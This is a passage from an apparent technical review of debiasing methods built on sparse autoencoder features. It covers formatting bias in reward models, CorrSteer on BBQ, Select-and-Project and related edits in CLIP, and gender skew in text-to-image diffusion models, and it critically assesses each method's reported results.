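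where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, a feature with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1 scores 5, while one with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 10. The rule can therefore prefer a weak but steady response to Markdown over a strong, variable one.

Sun and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring features from layers 0 to 9. The public dictionaries they used came from the base Llama model and reconstructed the reward models' activations badly in later layers. Most of the top candidates were in layers 1 to 3, which makes sense because a pair of asterisks is a superficial cue. Searching by label would probably have missed some of these features. One feature active on the asterisks around bold text has a label about "key features or attributes of items or concepts", and another that responds to emphasis marks has a label about programming.

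The edit set the ten features to zero and passed on the autoencoder's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error. Sun and colleagues compared this edit with subtracting the mean difference between the Markdown and plain activations, computed from the same pairs. The table averages their results over the six reward models.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
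| No edit | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 69.5% |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 69.9% |
| Mean difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% | 51.5% |

The loss on the Easy part is expected, since the edit reduces how much correct responses benefit from their formatting. The Normal part better measures ordinary accuracy, and the score there fell by only one point. But the gap between Easy and Hard, which measures how much appearance matters, shrank only from 42 points to 29.5. About 70% of the gap remained, perhaps partly because the reward models also respond to length and other aspects of style.

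Sun and colleagues conclude from the last row that removing the bias requires a sparse decomposition, but the comparison is too weak to support that. In one reward model, Skywork, subtracting the mean difference lowered Easy accuracy from 88.9% to 20.8% and raised Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%, so the model strongly preferred plain text. The subtraction seems to have been too strong. Each layer's difference includes what earlier layers added to the residual stream, so subtracting it at every layer removes some of the same signal repeatedly. Subtracting less, or moving both versions to their midpoint as in the hiring experiments, would have tested the labelled direction more fairly.

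The main comparison also lacks a run that reconstructs the activations without setting any feature to zero. Reconstruction at a single layer shifted Skywork's scores by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, so some of the improvement could come from reconstruction alone.

The chosen features also worked on other reward models, but with larger losses in accuracy. When Sun and colleagues applied Skywork's ten features to a model called Tulu, its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the Hard part but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the Easy part and by 10 points on the Normal part. When they chose features on Tulu itself, Normal accuracy hardly changed. Selection also needed a fair number of pairs. With 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the ten features were the same, but Skywork's gain on the Hard part fell from 9.2 points to 1.4.

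For Markdown, it is easier to strip the markup from both responses before scoring them, but Sun and colleagues don't compare their method with this. Editing features makes more sense for a style that is hard to strip, such as politeness. They tested this by adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect responses in 200 pairs about maths and code. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and setting politeness features to zero raised it to 66.0%. That gain is only ten pairs, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. The same method also worked on a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B, where Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8% and Normal accuracy stayed the same.

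Choosing the features didn't require knowing which responses were correct, but someone had to suspect a style first, because the method used pairs of responses that differ only in that style.

### Correlating features with correct BBQ answers

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, select features by whether the model gets the answer right. They let a model answer up to 4,000 questions and record each feature's activation while it generates the answer. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they compute the ordinary correlation

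$$r_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(f_i,\, y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(f_i)\,\text{Var}(y)}}$$

and take the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer. The steering strength is the feature's average activation on correctly answered questions, so nobody has to tune it. Steering starts at the last token of the prompt.

A feature can correlate with correct answers without causing them, so Cho and colleagues test each selected feature by steering with it alone on separate validation questions, and drop those that don't raise accuracy. On BBQ, this pruning kept 7 of 25 features in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 14 of 31 for ambiguous questions and 17 of 31 for disambiguated ones.

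| BBQ accuracy | Gemma, ambiguous | Gemma, disambiguated | Llama, ambiguous | Llama, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.46% | 75.38% | 83.97% | 90.07% |
| One feature in total | 62.39% | 75.70% | 83.98% | 90.13% |
| One feature per layer | 62.06% | 76.53% | 86.83% | 90.30% |
| One per layer, pruned | 66.00% | 76.48% | 87.10% | 90.33% |
| Labelled contrastive vector | 62.40% | 76.32% | – | – |

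The improvement is almost entirely on ambiguous questions, and in Gemma most of it depends on pruning. Before pruning, the features did about as well as a labelled contrastive vector. Cho and colleagues did not apply the same filter to that vector, and they don't report a comparison with an anti-bias prompt.

Cho and colleagues also selected separate features for ambiguous and disambiguated questions. In real use, no one marks in advance whether the text contains the answer, so applying one set of features to both kinds is a more realistic test. They ran this test on Gemma with the unpruned features. The features chosen on ambiguous questions slightly raised accuracy on disambiguated ones, from 75.4% to 76.1%.

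### Social groups or "unknown"

The correct answer to every ambiguous BBQ question is "unknown", so a feature that correlates with success on these questions also correlates with answering "unknown". Selecting features by this correlation cannot distinguish a feature that weakens a stereotype from one that makes the model abstain.

The selected features have little to do with social groups. In Gemma, none of the descriptions of the 50 features chosen for the two kinds of BBQ question mentions a social group. Most concern code, formatting or scientific text, and the feature that correlates best with success on ambiguous questions (0.55) supposedly represents phrases about scientific research. A layer 18 feature described as concerning gender and the options in forms was selected for MMLU, the general-knowledge test, presumably because it responds to lists of options.

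Llama's features are easier to connect with the task. They include one for "neutrality and balance in discourse", one for mixed opinions and one for equality of rights. The first resembles the neutrality feature that lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's bias scores, and here too it is unclear whether the model became fairer or more cautious.

One Gemma feature that the method did not select is described as relating to decisions and choices in social situations. Its activation correlates at −0.46 with correct answers to ambiguous questions and at +0.23 with correct answers to disambiguated ones. This pattern would be expected if the feature is active when the model picks one of the people, which is wrong when the text doesn't contain the answer and usually right when it does.

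Features chosen on MMLU raised Gemma's accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions by 4.9 points, compared with 3.0 for the unpruned features chosen on those questions themselves. MMLU has nothing to do with stereotypes, so the gain must come from something more general about answering multiple-choice questions. Part of the gain may come from better formatting, because Gemma sometimes fails to reply with one of the option letters. But when Cho and colleagues removed the formatting features and kept those described as being about medicine, research, maths and chemistry, accuracy on ambiguous questions was 63.9%, higher than with the full set.

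The features chosen on ambiguous questions did not lower accuracy on disambiguated ones, so the steered model does not appear to answer "unknown" indiscriminately. More likely, the features improved Gemma's judgement of when to answer "unknown", or its handling of the format. Cho and colleagues report accuracy on BBQ but no bias score, so it is unclear whether the remaining guesses are any less stereotyped.

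Cho and colleagues measure side effects as the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong. On MMLU, steering Gemma with one feature per layer changed 879 answers, 21% of them from right to wrong. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples changed 2,724, 41% of them from right to wrong, and reached almost the same accuracy (55.8% against 55.5%). This is an advantage for steering, but they did not fine-tune on BBQ.

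On ambiguous BBQ questions, the pruned features corrected an average of 1,589 of Gemma's answers and spoiled none. The correct answer to these questions is always "unknown", so pushing the model towards "unknown" can't spoil an answer. Disambiguated questions are a harder test, and on those the pruned features corrected 164 of Llama's answers and spoiled 111. The measure also covers only the task being tested, so it would miss damage to the model's other abilities.

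The method can target social bias more directly if it selects features using scores that measure that bias. In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues selected features by their correlation with bias labels on a set of stereotyped texts. A classifier's fairness score for the model's output rose from 0.18 to 0.62 for gender and from 0.31 to 0.77 for race. They warn that the same procedure can amplify bias, citing an increase in the gender score from 0.177 to 0.922, but those two numbers come from different tests. In the amplification test, steering raised the score only from 0.897 to 0.922.

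CorrSteer requires an answer key, but not matched pairs of texts. BBQ's answer key already defines which answers count as unbiased, so the feature selection is fully supervised.

### Encoder directions in image search

Dictionaries also work on models that process images. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space, so a search for "a photo of a doctor" returns the images whose vectors are closest to the vector for that phrase. The search is biased if those images are mostly of men.

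Setting features to zero subtracts their decoder directions. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* that these are the wrong directions to remove. The encoder directions are the ones that detect gender, so removing gender should mean removing whatever they detect.

Their method, Select-and-Project, starts with images labelled by gender. For each feature, it compares the encoder's output before the threshold on images of men and of women, and keeps the 16 features whose two distributions lie furthest apart. A small classifier then learns weights wᵢ for predicting gender from those 16 outputs. Adding up the encoder directions with these weights gives a single gender axis, which the method projects out:

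$$\mathbf{u} = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|^2}\,\mathbf{u}$$

A two-dimensional example with one feature shows how the edits differ. Let the encoder direction be (1, 0), the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold zero. The image of a man has the vector (2, 1), so the feature's activation is 2. The image of a woman has the vector (0, 1), so the feature is inactive.

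| Edit | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Setting the feature to zero | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Projecting out the decoder direction | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| Projecting out the encoder direction | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Only the last edit makes the two vectors identical. Setting the feature to zero makes their second coordinates differ, though they were equal before.

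However, the example works because the two images differ only along the encoder direction. Suppose the woman's vector were (1.4, 0.2) instead, so that they differed along the decoder direction. Projecting out the decoder direction would then leave both vectors at (0.8, −0.6), while projecting out the encoder direction would leave them still different, at (0, 1) and (0, 0.2). A direction that detects gender well need not be the one along which men and women differ, so choosing which direction to project out requires experiments as well as geometry.

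Bărbălau and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on CLIP's vectors for about 37 million images. They tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for gender and hair colour. For each search, they compared the gender mix of the top 500 results with that of the whole collection, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the collection were evenly split, results that were 74% one gender would have a divergence of about 0.12. To check for damage, they measured how well hair colour could still be identified from the edited vectors, using the score for the group with the worst result, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

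| Edit on CelebA | Gender divergence | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Features chosen by a linear probe, set to zero | 0.260 | 0.521 |
| Features chosen by distribution, set to zero | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Same features, 16 decoder directions projected out | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Same features, 16 encoder directions projected out | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Same features, one combined decoder axis | 0.099 | 0.752 |
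| Same features, one combined encoder axis | 0.079 | 0.752 |

The method reduced the divergence to 0.079, about 30% lower than with unedited CLIP. The headline improvement of up to 3.2 times is relative to the usual way of using autoencoders, which gave a divergence of 0.260, far worse than no edit. On FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age, the method reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.048. The usual approach reduced it to 0.057, so the improvement was a factor of only 1.2.

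The full results favor encoder directions more than the headline result does. When features were chosen by distribution, encoder directions beat decoder directions in both versions of the CelebA test. When features were chosen by a linear probe, encoder directions did better on FairFace, but on CelebA the combined decoder axis did very slightly better than the encoder axis. Decoder directions were clearly better in only one comparison, which used features chosen by their similarity to text prompts and projected out all 16 directions.

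Projecting out all 16 directions removed more bias but made hair colour much harder to identify from the vectors. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that the features represent combinations such as "human and male" or "human and female". Removing both kinds would also remove what faces have in common, including hair. The classifier's weights for the two kinds have opposite signs, so the shared part largely cancels and the combined axis is closer to gender alone.

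They also trained a gender classifier directly on CLIP's vectors and projected out its direction. This increased the divergence to 0.146, perhaps because a classifier with access to every dimension can rely on cues that only correlate with gender, and restricting it to 16 features limits this. This is one of the few cases where a dictionary improved on a labelled direction from the same data. But they didn't try the difference in means, which is more commonly used to remove a concept.

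BendVLM, an existing method that adjusts the search prompt using labelled images, did much better than Select-and-Project alone, with a divergence of 0.019. Combining the two lowered this to 0.010. BendVLM has the advantage of adapting to each search, whereas Select-and-Project uses the same gender axis for every search. Both methods depend on gender labels. Select-and-Project used half the images as its labelled reference set, and only its dictionary was learned without labels.

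### When random features work as well

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, used the usual method of setting features to zero. They trained dictionaries on face images or captions without demographic labels, then used the labels to pick features. A feature qualified for a group if it was active on at least 90% of that group's images and on less than 90% of each other group's images. In each group, they set the qualifying feature with the highest average activation to zero. They then replaced CLIP's vector with a mixture of 60% reconstruction and 40% original.

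They measured bias by how far the top 1,000 search results skewed towards one group. For searches that named an occupation, editing the image side of CLIP reduced the gender skew from 33.5 to 21.5, and editing the text side reduced it to 16.2. A skew of 33.5 means that about 70% of the results show one gender, and 16.2 means about 59% do.

An and colleagues also set randomly chosen features to zero, a control that the reward model study lacked. For images, gender skew was 18.8 without any edit, 14.1 with random features zeroed and 13.9 with the gender features zeroed, so almost all of the improvement came from passing the vectors through the autoencoder rather than from the choice of features. The choice did matter for age, where skew was 95.8 with random features zeroed and 83.2 with the age features zeroed, and for race, where it was 61.0 with random features and 55.8 with the race features.

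The autoencoder may have reduced gender bias by discarding detail. With 100% reconstruction, the gender skew fell further, to 10.6, but accuracy on an easy test with ten kinds of object dropped from 99.5% to 59.1%. An and colleagues chose 60% reconstruction because accuracy was still 97.5% at that setting.

InternVL2 is a model that answers questions about images. After the same edit, its accuracy on image questions modelled on BBQ rose from 83.8% to 86.7% for gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% for age. The correct answer to these questions is that the image doesn't settle them, so a model that had only become more cautious would also score higher.

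### Gender in generated images

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by an encoded version of the prompt. When the prompt is for a photo of a person with a particular job, they tend to show someone of the same gender almost every time.

In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) look for the cause of bias inside the network that removes the noise. They train a dictionary on the network's activations, and a small classifier that predicts an attribute such as gender from the same activations. They rank the dictionary's features by how much each contributes to the classifier's prediction, using integrated gradients, the technique used to trace the profession classifier's circuit. They then scale the top features up or down, or add a constant to them, until the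 generated images have the mix they want. No one has to name the features, but the ranking depends on a classifier trained to predict the attribute.

A few months later, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, edited the encoded prompt instead. They trained a dictionary on the text encoder's activations for the biographies in Bias in Bios, the data set behind the professor and nurse classifier. For each profession, they averaged the feature activations over men's biographies and over women's, and took the difference, Δ**f**. With **D** for the matrix of decoder directions, the edit to the activation at the job title is

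$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \gamma\,\mathbf{D}\,\Delta\mathbf{f}$$

where γ is a small negative number. For a profession that isn't in the data, the method uses a weighted average of the known professions' differences.

This is very close to an ordinary labelled vector, because **D**Δ**f** is the difference in means minus the part in the reconstruction error. Wu and colleagues don't compare the two, so we can't tell from their experiment what the dictionary contributed. The selection also used a gender and a profession label for every biography, making this the most heavily labelled of the image methods.

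To measure bias, they generated ten images for each of 83 professions from prompts such as "a photo of a person who works as a nurse", and had another model classify the gender of the person shown. If a profession p gets Mₚ images of men and Wₚ of women, then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{83}\sum_{p} \frac{\max(M_p,\, W_p)}{10}$$

A skew of 100% means each profession always gets only one gender, and 50% means an even split. A model that chose by tossing a fair coin would average about 62%, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly.

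In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit lowered the skew only slightly, from 85.2% to 83.5%. On version 2.1, a competing method that projects gender out of the prompt had a lower skew (76.6%) than Wu and colleagues' method (82.5%), although they say theirs had the lowest skew on every model. The competing method did show the wrong gender more often when the prompt specified one. In SDXL, a larger model, Wu and colleagues' edit reduced the skew by more than 6%, but the Inception Score, a common measure of image quality and variety, fell from 13.8 to 10.3. The score hardly changed in the three smaller models.

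The formula may explain why the skew changed so little. Δ**f** always points from women to men, and γ is always negative, so the edit pushes every profession towards women. That should reduce the skew for plumbers, but it would increase the skew for nurses if the model already draws nearly all of them as women. To balance both, the sign of γ would have to depend on which gender the model favours for each job.
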